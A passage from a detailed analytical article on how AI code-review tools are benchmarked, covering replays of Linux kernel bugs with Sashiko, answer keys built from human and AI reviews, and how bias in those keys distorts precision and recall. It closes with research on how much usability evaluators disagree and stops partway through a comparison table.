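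Haiku's published totals imply that it made about 100 findings on the real pull requests and matched about 11 of roughly 236 labels, for a precision of about 11% and a recall of about 5%. If the labels' only fault is that they omit some real bugs, F1 would rise only to 0.47 even if all 89 unmatched findings were real, because Haiku would still have missed 225 labelled problems. But 236 labels is nearly five per pull request, and many fixes probably repair a single bug. If each pull request had only one labelled bug, the 11 matches were to different bugs, and the 89 other findings were also real, F1 would be 0.84, almost the same as on the synthetic samples. That is very unlikely, but it means that bad labels could in principle explain nearly all of the drop.

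Kumar and colleagues got a better indication in the same paper when they tested Haiku on Martian's 50 real pull requests, for which people had listed 136 issues.

| Test of Claude Haiku 4.5 | Source of the labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic samples | The inserted bugs | 0.847 |
| Martian's 50 pull requests | 136 issues selected by people | 0.364 |
| 50 bug-fix pull requests | Every section that the fix changed | 0.066 |

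If the two sets of real pull requests are equally difficult, about 40% of the drop comes from the labels and about 60% remains with better labels. This split is rough because the sets came from different projects and used different AI judges. Martian's list is probably also incomplete, which would make 0.364 too low. Haiku is still likely to be much worse on real changes than on short synthetic ones, but by far less than 92%.

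The difference is large enough to make a seeding estimate badly wrong. Haiku found about 80% of the synthetic bugs but only 41% of Martian's issues. If a team planted bugs like the synthetic ones and Haiku also found 30 natural bugs, the team would estimate a total of about 38 natural bugs. If Haiku's recall on natural bugs were actually 41%, the total would be about 73, and Haiku would have missed 43 bugs rather than eight.

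### Replaying old bugs with Sashiko

Old changes avoid this problem because their bugs occurred naturally. Tests of Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, use the kernel's records to find these bugs. When developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" tag that names the commit (a recorded change to the code) that introduced it. A team can run its reviewer on that commit and check whether it reports the bug.

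Roman Gushchin, a Google engineer, announced Sashiko in March 2026. The tool examines each patch in several stages, checking for problems with memory use, locking and security, among others, and then tries to filter out its own false alarms. According to the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* page, the tool found 53.6% of the bugs behind the last 1,000 commits with these tags, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gushchin (2026) writes in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* that the figure had been in the low 30s a couple of months earlier. He also notes that some of the bugs, such as performance problems, are very hard or impossible to see by reading the code.

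The project's page calls this result "in some sense" above the human level because human reviewers missed all of these bugs, but the test includes only bugs that they missed. Suppose developers submit patches containing 1,000 bugs and human reviewers catch 800 of them. The other 200 enter the kernel, and Sashiko finds 107 of those in a replay. Human recall is 0% on the replayed bugs but 80% overall. The replay doesn't show how many of the 800 Sashiko would have caught. It suggests that Sashiko could catch about half of the known bugs that get past human reviewers, which is valuable even if Sashiko is worse than human reviewers overall.

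Like Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the replay includes only bugs that somebody found and fixed. Bugs that nobody has noticed may be harder to find, so Sashiko's recall on all the bugs that human reviewers miss could be below 53.6%. Its recall on all submitted bugs could be higher, since AI agents in Yang and colleagues' benchmark did better on the bugs that reviewers had caught before the merge. If developers increasingly use AI to find old bugs, replay sets will contain more bugs that AI finds easily.

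Gemini's training data may also include some of the fixes and the emails discussing them. Using the latest 1,000 fixes reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A stricter test would include only fixes published after the training data ends. It would also hide the kernel's later history from the reviewer, because Sashiko can send the model related commits, one of which might be the fix.

### How often is Sashiko wrong?

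A replay can't estimate the false positive rate, since a comment that doesn't match the known bug may still be right. The project's page puts Sashiko's rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most of the false positives as a grey zone. This presumably means that under 20% of Sashiko's findings are wrong.

Some kernel developers think the share of wrong comments is much higher. Andrew Morton, who oversees the kernel's memory-management code, announced in March 2026 that he would not accept patches until their authors had resolved or convincingly refuted all of Sashiko's questions. Stoakes (2026), who helps maintain the same code, objected in the thread *mm/huge_memory* that only about half of Sashiko's comments had been right in his experience. He said the wrong ones were sometimes wildly irrelevant and took serious time to decode. Morton answered that 50%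 was "plenty high enough" to justify checking the comments. A month later, a graphics developer also put Sashiko's success rate at about half but found even its mistakes helpful. Morton (2026) replied in *Re: khugepaged: mTHP support* that he would be happy with much less than 50%.

Part of the dispute is about whether to count reviews or individual findings. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), a blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, reports that Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% and Stoakes pointed out that this was per review. The post's data include 466 findings from 204 reviews, or about 2.3 per review. If a review counts as a hit when at least one finding is right, and each finding is right or wrong independently of the others, a 60% hit rate per review requires only about a third of the findings to be right.

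As at Google, developers may also count correct but unwanted comments as false positives. Gushchin wrote that Sashiko was rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes raised issues of little value. According to the blog post, about 9% of findings concerned bugs that predated the patch. Those comments may be correct, but they give the author a problem that the patch didn't cause.

No one in this dispute has published a random sample of Sashiko's comments with experts' verdicts. Even 100 comments would be enough to tell 80% precision from 50%. Stoakes suggested letting developers mark each comment with a tick or a cross. That would be easier, but it would have the same problem as Tricorder's buttons if few people used it.

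Agreement on the rate might not end the argument. By OpenAI's formula, a comment that is probably wrong is still worth posting if missing a real bug would do enough harm, and a kernel bug can affect a huge number of people. But maintainers do much of the checking, and Stoakes complained that they were already overloaded. In July 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, rebuked opponents of AI in kernel review and called AI "clearly a useful" tool (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*). His support is a reason to use such tools, but it doesn't show how often Sashiko is wrong.

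*False positive identification rate* (iabervon, 2026), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, points out that a reviewer could catch half the bugs and still make the code worse if its convincing false alarms led developers to add new ones. Another reader replied that Sashiko was rarely both confident and wrong. A replay can't show whether false alarms lead to new bugs either, because nobody acts on the reviewer's comments.

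### Testing on code believed to be sound

Evaluators can also do the opposite of a replay, giving the reviewer code that people believe is sound and counting how often it objects, as Zeng and colleagues did with their clean pull requests.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) tested models this way on short Python programs. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify each block of code as correct or incorrect and rewrite it if necessary. The test set contained 492 AI-written blocks, 234 of which passed all their tests, and 164 reference solutions from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Even with a description of the problem, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 58% of the reference solutions and Gemini rejected 33%.

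The study's best-known figure, that up to 24.8% of correct blocks drew incorrect suggestions, actually measures how often the model's rewrite of a correct block failed the tests. The 24.8% appears to come from Gemini's work on the reference solutions without problem descriptions. The highest figure for the 492 blocks was 23.8%. Both may be somewhat too high as measures of bad advice, because the researchers counted indentation and formatting errors as failures, and about 5% of all outputs had such errors.

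The false-positive rate also depends on what the reviewer has to do. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on correct and buggy versions of over 700 programming tasks. In one condition the models only answered yes or no, and in another they also had to explain and fix any problem. The table shows two of the models' results on HumanEval.

| | Correct code rejected | Buggy code accepted |
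|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, yes or no | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, explain and fix | 36.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o, explain and fix | 73.2% | 0% |

Both studies treat "correct" as the positive result, so they call a wrongly rejected program a false negative. Asking for an explanation and a fix made the models catch slightly more bugs and reject much more correct code. Half the programs in this test were buggy. If only 5% were buggy, 16% of Claude's rejections would be right with the short question and 13% with the long one. These models are old and the programs are short, so the rates are weak evidence of how current reviewers perform on real pull requests. But a team should measure how often its reviewer rejects correct code, using the same instructions it uses in practice.

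For larger programs, sound code is the hardest thing to find. Gushchin asked kernel developers for a vetted set of "officially perfect commits" to test Sashiko on. Stoakes (2026), in *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, doubted that the kernel had any and said there were certainly none among his own. Gushchin (2026), in his own *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, replied that this is "why it's so hard."

OpenAI's work on CriticGPT shows how unreliable such labels can be. OpenAI ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Second contractors who saw no critique reached the same conclusion for 6% of "flawless" answers. Some contractors may have believed a mistaken critique, but at least some of the critic's apparent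 false alarms were real problems.

A team can allow for hidden bugs if it can guess how common they are. Let c be the share of supposedly sound changes that contain a bug, r the share of those that the reviewer flags, and f its true false-positive rate. The share of changes it flags is

m = (1 − c)·f + c·r, so f = (m − c·r) / (1 − c).

Suppose 5% of the changes contain a hidden bug and the reviewer flags 80% of those. If it flags 15% of all the changes, its true false-positive rate is about 12%. If it flags only 5%, the true rate is about 1%, and most of its apparent false alarms are real bugs. So the better the reviewer, the more hidden bugs in the test set distort its measured false-positive rate.

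Pairs of buggy and fixed code avoid some of this difficulty. A team could run Sashiko on the 1,000 commits in their original form and again with the later fix included, and count how often it reports the known bug each time. If it reported the bug in 54% of the original versions and 10% of the fixed ones, it would be making some of these reports whether or not the bug was there. Because the test concerns only one bug per commit, other hidden bugs wouldn't affect the result, but the test would also miss false alarms about anything else.

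## SWE-PRBench and ReviewBench: answer keys built from other reviews

Sashiko's replays use bugs that surfaced after a merge. Old code reviews record many more known problems, because reviewers write down what they find and authors often fix it before merging. Several benchmarks use the reviewers' comments as an answer key and score an AI reviewer by how many of the same problems it reports.

Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, collected 350 merged pull requests from 65 open-source repositories, mostly in Python. Each had at least two substantive comments from human reviewers, and Kumar dropped any pull request where AI tools had written more than 30% of the comments. Eight models then reviewed a sample of 100. Given only the changed code and a short summary, they found between 21% and 31% of the issues that people had raised. (The paper's abstract gives 15–31%, but the lowest figure in its results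 is 21%.)

An AI judge, GPT-5.2, compared the models' comments with the human ones. It labelled a model's comment "confirmed" if a human comment described the same problem, in the same area of the code, and called for the same kind of change. A correct comment that no human had made was "plausible". A comment that got the facts wrong, or referred to code the model hadn't seen, was "fabricated". The scoring then paired comments one to one, so a model couldn't get credit twice for the same issue.

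The "plausible" label is useful because human reviewers don't mention everything. Depending on the model, 19–42% of comments were fabricated and the other 58–81% were confirmed or plausible. That second share is an upper limit on precision, since a comment can be true without pointing to a problem. However, a model's overall score is reduced if more than 70% of its comments are plausible.

Kumar checked the judge on 30 of its labels, ten of each kind, by applying the written rubric again without seeing the judge's verdicts. Kumar's labels matched the judge's on 25 of the 30, for a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.75. With so few labels, the true kappa could be from about 0.5 to 0.9.

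Ten "plausible" labels are also too few to rule out an error rate high enough to change the headline result. Suppose the judge labels 20 comments confirmed and 50 plausible. If one in ten of the plausible comments actually matches a human one, the model has 25 matches instead of 20, and its recall is a quarter higher. A sample of ten plausible labels would contain no such error about a third of the time. In a second check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabelled 127 comments and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 79% of them.

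Kumar concludes that AI review remains far below human expert performance, but no second person reviewed the same pull requests. Kumar instead assumes, based on earlier literature, that another human might find 50–70% of the issues. The models also had instructions to aim for four to six issues per pull request. If people had raised 25, a model following those instructions could find at most six, or 24%. The eight models are also old by now, so the 21–31% result is weak evidence about current reviewers.

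Zeng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the SWR-Bench answer key, which their students then checked. The model read each pull request's discussion and commit messages three times, each time listing the changes that reviewers had prompted. They kept a pull request only if the three lists were consistent. An AI judge checks whether a review covers each listed issue, and it agreed with people about 90% of the time. The consistency filter removes many extraction errors, but it also removes pull requests whose discussions were hard to interpret, and some of those probably had the subtlest problems.

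### What an incomplete key does to the scores

Suppose some code has 20 real problems, and a reviewer posts 10 findings, 6 of them real. Its precision is 60% and its recall is 30%. If the answer key holds a random half of the real problems, on average only 3 of the 6 real findings match an entry, so measured precision falls to 30%. Measured recall still averages 30%, because the reviewer finds, on average, 3 of the 10 problems in the key.

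Human reviewers don't pick problems at random, though. Say 10 of the 20 problems are easy to notice and 10 are hard, and the key holds 8 easy ones and 2 hard ones. Reviewer A finds 5 easy problems and 1 hard one, while Reviewer B finds 1 easy problem and 5 hard ones. Both post 4 false findings, so they have the same true precision and recall.

| | True value | Measured with a random key | Measured with a mostly easy key |
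|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A, precision | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| Reviewer A, recall | 30% | 30% | 42% |
| Reviewer B, precision | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Reviewer B, recall | 30% | 30% | 18% |

Because the key contains mostly easy problems, A looks more than twice as good as B. The key overstates A's recall and understates B's. B may well be the more valuable reviewer, since people are likely to miss the problems it finds.

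Let P and R be a reviewer's true precision and recall, k the share of all real problems that the key holds, and c the share of this reviewer's own real findings that the key holds. If every entry in the key is real and nobody makes a mistake in matching, then

measured precision = P·c, and measured recall = R·c / k.

Measured precision can't be higher than true precision, because c can't exceed 1. Measured recall is right if the key covers the reviewer's findings as well as it covers everything else (c = k), too high if the key covers them better, and too low if it covers them worse. In the example k is 0.5, so measured recall is too high for A (c = 0.7) and too low for B (c = 0.3).

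No one can measure k directly, but human comments seem to favour what is easy to see. In SWE-PRBench, Kumar classed 232 of the 350 pull requests as having an issue visible in the changed lines alone, and only 43 as having one that depended on other files. Some of that imbalance may be real, since new bugs are often in new lines. But reviewers mostly look at the changed lines, so they would overlook problems elsewhere more often.

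Many human comments are also about small things. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark, MCR-Bench, from 2,269 reviews that went through two or more rounds of comments and revisions. About 47% of the defects in its answer key are trivial or minor, and about 3% are critical or would block a merge. A reviewer that caught every trivial and minor defect and nothing else would have a recall of about 47%, so results by severity are much more informative than the total.

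### Deciding whether two findings are the same

Someone also has to decide whether a finding matches an entry in the key, and reviewers rarely use the same words. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a library for building Telegram bots. A human reviewer pointed out that a function would crash on a malformed keyboard layout because it looked inside the rows before checking that they were rows. Codex reported the same crash in different words. The two comments scored 0 out of 100 on BLEU, which counts shared phrases, and 55 out of 100 on a measure of similarity in meaning.

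Zheng and colleagues tested automatic methods for matching review comments to known defects. For 10% of the comments that models had written on MCR-Bench, four senior developers marked which known defects each comment identified. The researchers then compared each method's matches with the developers', using a form of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones.

| Matching method | Agreement with developers |
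|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence of words) | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 (shared phrases of up to four words) | 0.27 |
| AI judge rates the comment's quality | 0.55–0.60 |
| AI judge says whether the comment identifies a given defect | 0.67–0.73 |

The ranges cover three judge models. Asking a narrow yes-or-no question about one defect improved agreement more than switching from the worst judge to the best. An agreement of 0.73 still leaves a fair number of wrong matches. A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them, as it would for a judge of validity.

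False matches favour reviewers that post a lot of comments. Suppose the judge wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs. If a reviewer posts 5 findings, each issue it missed has about a 5% chance of a false match. If it posts 50, the chance is about 40%. SWE-PRBench pairs comments one to one, which stops one finding from matching several issues, but 50 findings can still produce many false matches.

Some benchmarks compare locations instead, counting a match if a finding refers to the same place in the code as an entry in the key. This takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but a reviewer can get credit for complaining about a variable's name on a line where the real problem is a crash. Matching by location also works badly for problems that involve several files, because two reviewers may reasonably attach the same concern to different files.

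### Adding what people missed

*AACR-Bench* addresses incompleteness by adding to the answer key. Its team took 200 pull requests from 50 popular repositories in ten programming languages and extracted 391 issues from the human reviews. Six AI models then reviewed the same code through two systems. After the team merged duplicates, about 80 engineers, each with at least two years' experience, checked the candidates. They also sorted them by type and noted how much of the codebase a reviewer would need to see to notice each one. The engineers confirmed 1,114 further issues, which brought the key to 1,505.

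People had therefore raised only 26% of the issues now known. If a reviewer's valid findings were spread evenly over the larger key, its precision measured against the human comments alone would be about a quarter of its precision against the larger key. The paper acknowledges that the larger key is also incomplete, so 26% is an upper limit on the share of all real problems that people raised.

Measured precision was low even with the larger key. With no extra context, GPT-5.2 had 47% recall and 7% precision, which implies about 50 comments per pull request. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an agent that could explore the code, had 10% recall and 40% precision, which implies about two comments per pull request. Many of GPT-5.2's roughly 9,400 unmatched comments were surely wrong or trivial, but the engineers had checked only the candidates from the runs that built the key, so a new run can produce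 a valid comment that none of them saw.

The matching may also make GPT-5.2 look better than it is. According to Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, *AACR-Bench* matches comments to known issues by location, and 50 comments scattered over a pull request will land near some of those issues by chance.

The team tested five of the six models that supplied candidates. Comparisons among those five may be reasonably fair, since findings from all of them could enter the key. Findings from a model released later could not, so its valid findings count as false if no earlier model or human had raised the same problem.

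Starting from AI-written candidates could also have biased the engineers. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes an experiment in which crowd workers labelled items with or without a model's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident and moved their answers towards the model's, without saving them time. The same model then scored higher when tested against those answers. The experiment used subjective questions, so the effect may be weaker for a crash that an engineer can reproduce, and would probably be stronger for comments about style or design.

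### Turning comments into tests

In their benchmark, c-CRAB, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues use tests instead of comparing texts. A language model first picks out human comments that describe a concrete, checkable issue, then writes a test for each one. The test must fail on the code as submitted and pass on the version after the fix. A coding agent then gets the submitted code and the human comment, but not the test, and tries to fix the problem. The researchers keep the comment only if the agent's version passes the test.

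To score an AI reviewer, they give its comments to the same coding agent, let the agent revise the code, and run the test. If the test passes, they count the issue as found, however the reviewer worded the comment. This assumes that the agent wouldn't have fixed the problem without the comment. Running the agent with an empty review would show how often it fixes the problem on its own.

| Reviewer | Comments | Tests that run the code (42) | Tests that inspect the source (192) | All 234 tests |
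|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin | 1,344 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 324 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

Human reviewers score 100% only because the researchers discarded every comment that didn't lead the agent to a passing fix. The 234 tests come from an initial 1,313 comments, so 82% were dropped. The comparison therefore measures how often the tools raised the particular issues that humans had raised, and doesn't show that humans are better reviewers.

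Most of the tests inspect the source code, for example by looking for a particular name, without running the program's functions. In one case, a human reviewer wanted a database field changed from a type with a length limit to one without. Claude Code noticed the same limit and suggested raising or documenting it. Its review failed because the test looks for the unlimited type. The human's fix was better, so the review arguably should fail, but the result then measures agreement about the solution as well as detection of the problem. On the 42 tests that run the code, three of the four tools tied at 16 passes and Devin had 13. Nearly all the difference between the tools comes from the tests that inspect the source.

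Two of the researchers also checked whether each of 50 tests captured the reviewer's concern. They agreed on 84% of the tests, which the paper cites as a sign that the tests are generally faithful. But that figure could include tests that both considered unfaithful, so the share that both considered faithful would have been more useful.

The paper contains an unusually direct measurement of how much an incomplete key lowers precision. The four tools posted 3,528 comments and passed 234 tests in total, counting a test once for each tool that passed it. If each pass corresponds to one comment, about 7% of the comments matched the key. Two people then read 92 of the tools' comments, from six randomly chosen pull requests, and judged 77 of them (84%) useful. If that share held for all the comments, the key would have missed more than nine in ten of the useful ones. The true share may be much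 lower, because the 84% includes suggestions for improvement as well as bugs, and six pull requests is a small sample. Even if only 50% were useful, precision would be about seven times the figure calculated from the key. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues sensibly use the tests to measure only recall.

### One set of pull requests, several winners

The offline half of Martian's benchmark, described in its *Code Review Benchmark* repository, uses the best-known answer key of this kind among vendors. It covers 50 pull requests from Sentry, Grafana, Cal.com, Discourse and Keycloak, which are open-source projects in five languages. People verified each entry and gave it a severity from low to critical. An AI judge then matches each tool's review against the entries.

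These come from the collection that Greptile and Augment Code had already used, so a new ranking based on it is not an independent replication, as Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* points out. But the answer keys differ. Greptile's had one bug per pull request, while Martian's has 173 entries by Qodo's count.

The difference between the keys may partly explain why Greptile's tool did so much worse in Augment Code's test than in Greptile's own. A key with one bug per pull request probably contains the most conspicuous bug in each, which would inflate recall, as the mostly easy key did for reviewer A. Augment Code's choice of additions to the key may also have favored its own reviewer, which came first in its test with an F1 score of 59% (Augment Code's *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on real world PRs*). Another vendor, Tenki, chose 50 pull requests that had introduced bugs into the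 same five projects and counted 122 bugs in them. Tenki's *AI Code Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) reports that Tenki's tool caught 84, or 69%, and that the next-best tool caught about half as many.

Vendors could get these results without being dishonest. A vendor that checks candidate bugs for its key will recognise the kinds of bug its own tool looks for, and that alone could raise its tool's c above every other tool's.

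### ReviewBench and the pooling of findings

GitHub's ReviewBench, from October 2026, is the most elaborate attempt so far to build a broad answer key. Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026), in *ReviewBench*, describe it as an open benchmark that draws its answers from several kinds of source. It uses 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test*. GitHub matched the mix of languages and repository sizes to those on its platform, but deliberately included fewer tiny changes. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI agents, has an unrelated benchmark of the same name.

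GitHub gathered candidate findings from human reviewers, later edits to the code, analysis tools and AI models. It then merged candidates that described the same issue and assessed each one with a common rubric. The candidates that passed make up the answer key, which GitHub calls the golden set.

Search-engine researchers have built answer keys in a similar way for decades. Nobody can read millions of documents to find every one relevant to a query. At the Text Retrieval Conference, which a US government institute has run since 1992, many teams submit ranked results for the same queries. Assessors pool the top results from different systems, often the first 100 from each, and judge only those. Every document outside the pool counts as irrelevant.

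Pooling works well if the systems are numerous and varied, but it penalises a system that didn't contribute. If a new search engine finds relevant documents that no earlier system ranked highly, no assessor has judged them, and they count as mistakes. The computer scientist Justin Zobel measured this penalty in 1998. For each system, he removed the relevant documents that only it had supplied, then scored it as if it were new. He found that comparisons between systems were fairly reliable, but the pools lacked many relevant documents, so every system's measured recall was too high.

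Pooled code reviews have the same weakness, and their findings are also harder to match. Search engines that find the same document return the same file, but code reviewers describe a bug in their own words. A judge has to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing, both when the benchmark's creators merge the candidates and again when they score a new reviewer.

### Grounded and augmented scores

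ReviewBench reports grounded and augmented scores to deal with findings outside the key. Grounded precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that match the key, and grounded recall is the share of the key that the reviewer finds. For the augmented scores, an AI judge also checks each unmatched finding and credits those it considers valid.

The reviewer with 10 findings, 6 of them real, has a grounded precision of 30% against the key that holds a random 10 of the 20 real problems. If the judge makes no mistakes, it accepts the 3 real findings that the key lacks, and augmented precision is 60%, which is correct. But if the judge accepts 95% of valid findings and 40% of invalid ones, augmented precision is about 75%, and the true value lies between the grounded and augmented scores. If the judge is too strict, both scores are too low.

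Augmented recall is harder to interpret. It presumably adds the reviewer's extra valid findings to both the numerator and the denominator, which would give this reviewer (3 + 3) / (10 + 3), or 46%, although its true recall is 30%. The score would be too high because the denominator includes all the real problems this reviewer found but only some of those it missed. The denominator also differs between reviewers. GitHub therefore has good reason to compare systems by grounded recall and to use the augmented scores only to look at each system individually.

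Grounded recall therefore matters most for a ranking, and it depends entirely on what is in the key. GitHub has already relied on such results for its own product. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that two models together caught 66.2% of ReviewBench's critical bugs at $3 per review, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model set-up.

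### Who supplied the answers?

An AI-written news item criticised the key, citing a count of ReviewBench's public files. By that count, about 45% of the key's true findings came from GitHub's own Copilot and 1.5% from people. The item also objected to a 96.6% figure from the key's validation, because the check covered only findings already labelled "true". Both criticisms would matter if they are right, but the numbers still need to be checked against the files.

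Suppose the key holds 100 issues, and Copilot alone supplied 45 of them. Copilot and a rival each find 40% of the other 55, or 22. The rival also finds 40% of Copilot's 45, or 18. Copilot won't find all of its own issues again, because two runs of the same model can report different bugs, but say it finds 80%, or 36. Copilot's grounded recall is then 58% and the rival's is 40%, although they are equally good at finding issues that neither supplied.

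The real advantage could be smaller, because the files may credit only one source for an issue that several raised. In that case, Copilot was the sole source of fewer than 45% of the issues. GitHub could measure the advantage with Zobel's method, by rescoring each reviewer without the issues that only that reviewer supplied. In the example, Copilot's score would fall from 58% to 40%. To compare two reviewers that both contributed, it would be fairer to drop the issues that either one alone supplied and score both on the rest.

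The bias is less serious when GitHub compares versions of Copilot, since they all benefit from it to some extent. Combining several runs of a model into a single review improved Copilot's benchmark scores, and GitHub then tried the change on real users. The share of comments that led to code changes, as judged by an AI model, rose by 8%. Recall, which GitHub estimates from how much further human review is needed, rose by 13.6%. This is some evidence that gains on the benchmark carry over to daily work, but it doesn't show that the benchmark ranks Copilot fairly against its competitors. Even among versions of Copilot, the answer key would favour one that uses the same models as the version that supplied the answers.

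People raised 1.5% of the issues in the key, so a reviewer that missed all of those and found everything else would have a recall of 98.5%. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues found that AI tools comment much less than people do on design, documentation and maintainability, and more on tests and unusual inputs. A key that comes almost entirely from machines probably has the same emphasis, which would make high recall on it weak evidence that a tool can replace a human reviewer. The low human share isn't necessarily a fault in the method, though. Even in *AACR-Bench*, where the team chose pull requests with plenty of human comments, people supplied only 26% of the key, and many ordinary pull requests get almost no human comments.

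Validating only the findings labelled "true" measures the key's precision but not its completeness. Suppose GitHub assessed 1,000 candidates and accepted 500. If 96.6% of those are right, the key has 483 real issues and 17 false ones. An accurate reviewer can then reach at most 96.6% recall, and any reviewer that makes the same mistakes gets credit for them. If the rubric also wrongly rejected 10% of the other 500 candidates, the key is missing 50 real issues. The 96.6% would be the same if the rubric had wrongly rejected none or 200.

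The augmented scores might not recover those 50 issues. If the AI judge applies the same rubric, it is likely to reject them again when a reviewer reports them, so a reviewer that was right about them would lose precision under the augmented scores too. People who don't know the original labels could check a random sample of the rejected candidates to estimate how many were wrongly rejected. With a sample of 200 and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error would be about 4 points.

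Zhou and Carderera de Diego have invited other researchers to examine the benchmark's assumptions and help improve the method, and GitHub treats tests with users as the final measure. Outsiders can inspect the test data. If GitHub has published where each finding came from and which candidates it rejected, they can do both the rescoring and the check of rejected candidates.

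## Design review: usability experts and AI critics who list different problems

ReviewBench's answer key depends on someone deciding whether each candidate is a real problem. Running the code can show whether a reported crash is real, but there is often no such test for a complaint that a menu is confusing, and experienced people who examine the same screen tend to list different problems. Usability researchers have been measuring these differences since the 1990s.

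Usability experts do much of their work through heuristic evaluation. An evaluator checks an interface against a short list of design principles, such as keeping users informed about what the system is doing, and writes down each violation. The most common list is usability researcher Jakob Nielsen's ten principles. Evaluators then rate each problem's severity from 0 (not a problem) to 4 (a catastrophe that must be fixed before release).

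### The evaluator effect

In *The evaluator effect* (2003), Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies of heuristic evaluation, cognitive walkthroughs and thinking-aloud studies. In a cognitive walkthrough, the evaluator goes through a task step by step and asks whether a new user would know what to do. In a thinking-aloud study, the evaluator watches users who describe their thoughts as they work. Average agreement between two evaluators who used the same method on the same system ranged from 5% to 65%, and no method was consistently better than the others. Evaluators disagreed about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones, and experienced evaluators disagreed too.

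Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute the disagreement between evaluators to three kinds of vagueness. Evaluators are vague about what users want to accomplish, so they try out different tasks. Vague procedures let them stick too closely to their first impressions. And the criteria are so loose that almost anything can count as a problem. Hertzum and Jacobsen think this disagreement can't be eliminated, and recommend using several evaluators.

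Usability evaluators report different problems even when they watch the same recordings. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John), four evaluators analysed four videotaped sessions and found 93 problems between them. Only 20% of the problems were found by all four evaluators, and 46% were each found by only one. Professionals do not do much better. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), nine professionals analysed the same set of sessions, and each reported on average a third of the problems that the group reported.

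### Any-two agreement

The percentages in Hertzum and Jacobsen's review are any-two agreement, the number of problems two evaluators share divided by the number that either of them lists:

any-two agreement = shared / (shared + only A + only B).

If one evaluator lists 10 problems, another lists 8, and 3 are on both lists, there are 15 different problems and agreement is 3/15, or 20%. With more than two evaluators, the measure is the average over all pairs. *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, by Lewis and Sauro, gives an example with four evaluators, where agreement across the six pairs ranges from 25% to 48% and averages 41%.

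Kappa doesn't suit open lists because it depends on the number of problems that neither evaluator listed, which nobody knows. In the example, kappa is −0.64 if that number is zero, 0.27 if it is 85 and 0.33 if it is 985. A chi-square test, which checks whether two sets of verdicts are related, has the same weakness. If the table includes only problems that at least one evaluator listed, the evaluators will always seem to avoid each other's findings.

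Differences in list length limit any-two agreement. If one reviewer lists 10 problems and another lists 50, their agreement can't exceed 20%, even if the longer list contains everything in the shorter one. AI reviewers often write long lists, so their agreement with people can be low for this reason alone.

In *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, Sauro collected 33 results and found a median overlap of 27% between evaluators' problem lists. The lowest, 4%, came from a study in which four teams listed 162 problems with a calendar program, only one of which was on every list. For evaluators who watched the same users, Sauro reports a median of 59% from nine results, but his table marks ten such results, with a median of about 51%. Either way, two people who watch the same test should expect to share only about half of the problems they find.

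### Deciding which problems are the same

All these figures depend on who compares the lists. If a strict judge accepted only one of the three matches in the example above, agreement would fall from 20% to 1/17, or 6%. A lenient judge who saw six matches would get 6/12, or 50%. Sauro found only one study that defined when two descriptions referred to the same problem.

Hornbæk and Frøkjær had fifty novices run usability tests and then match the problems they found, alone and in teams. Ten experts matched the same problems independently. Agreement between evaluators was about 40%, and the evaluator effect was similar in size whoever did the matching. Yet the individuals, teams and experts fundamentally disagreed about which problems were the same. Hornbæk and Frøkjær conclude that researchers shouldn't assume a correct matching exists.

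Software can match problem descriptions consistently, but someone still has to choose how similar two descriptions must be to count as a match. The system in *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then merges descriptions whose similarity exceeds a threshold. The paper acknowledges that the threshold affects the final list. If it is too low, the system merges distinct problems, and if it is too high, the system counts the same problem several times.

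### How AI critics compare with experts

Three experiments compared language models' lists of problems with experts' lists. The overlap figures are for one model and a whole group of experts, so they aren't comparable with the figures for any two individuals.

| | Duan and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues | Guerino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Designs | 12 mobile screens | 2 mobile apps | 1 website |
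| AI findings | 63 | 279 | 68 |
| AI findings judged valid | 38 (60%) | 184 (66%) | 41 (60%) |
| Experts' findings | 91 | 147 | 66 |
| Found by both | 29 | 85–147 | 14 |
| Overlap | 29% | 35–80% | 15% |

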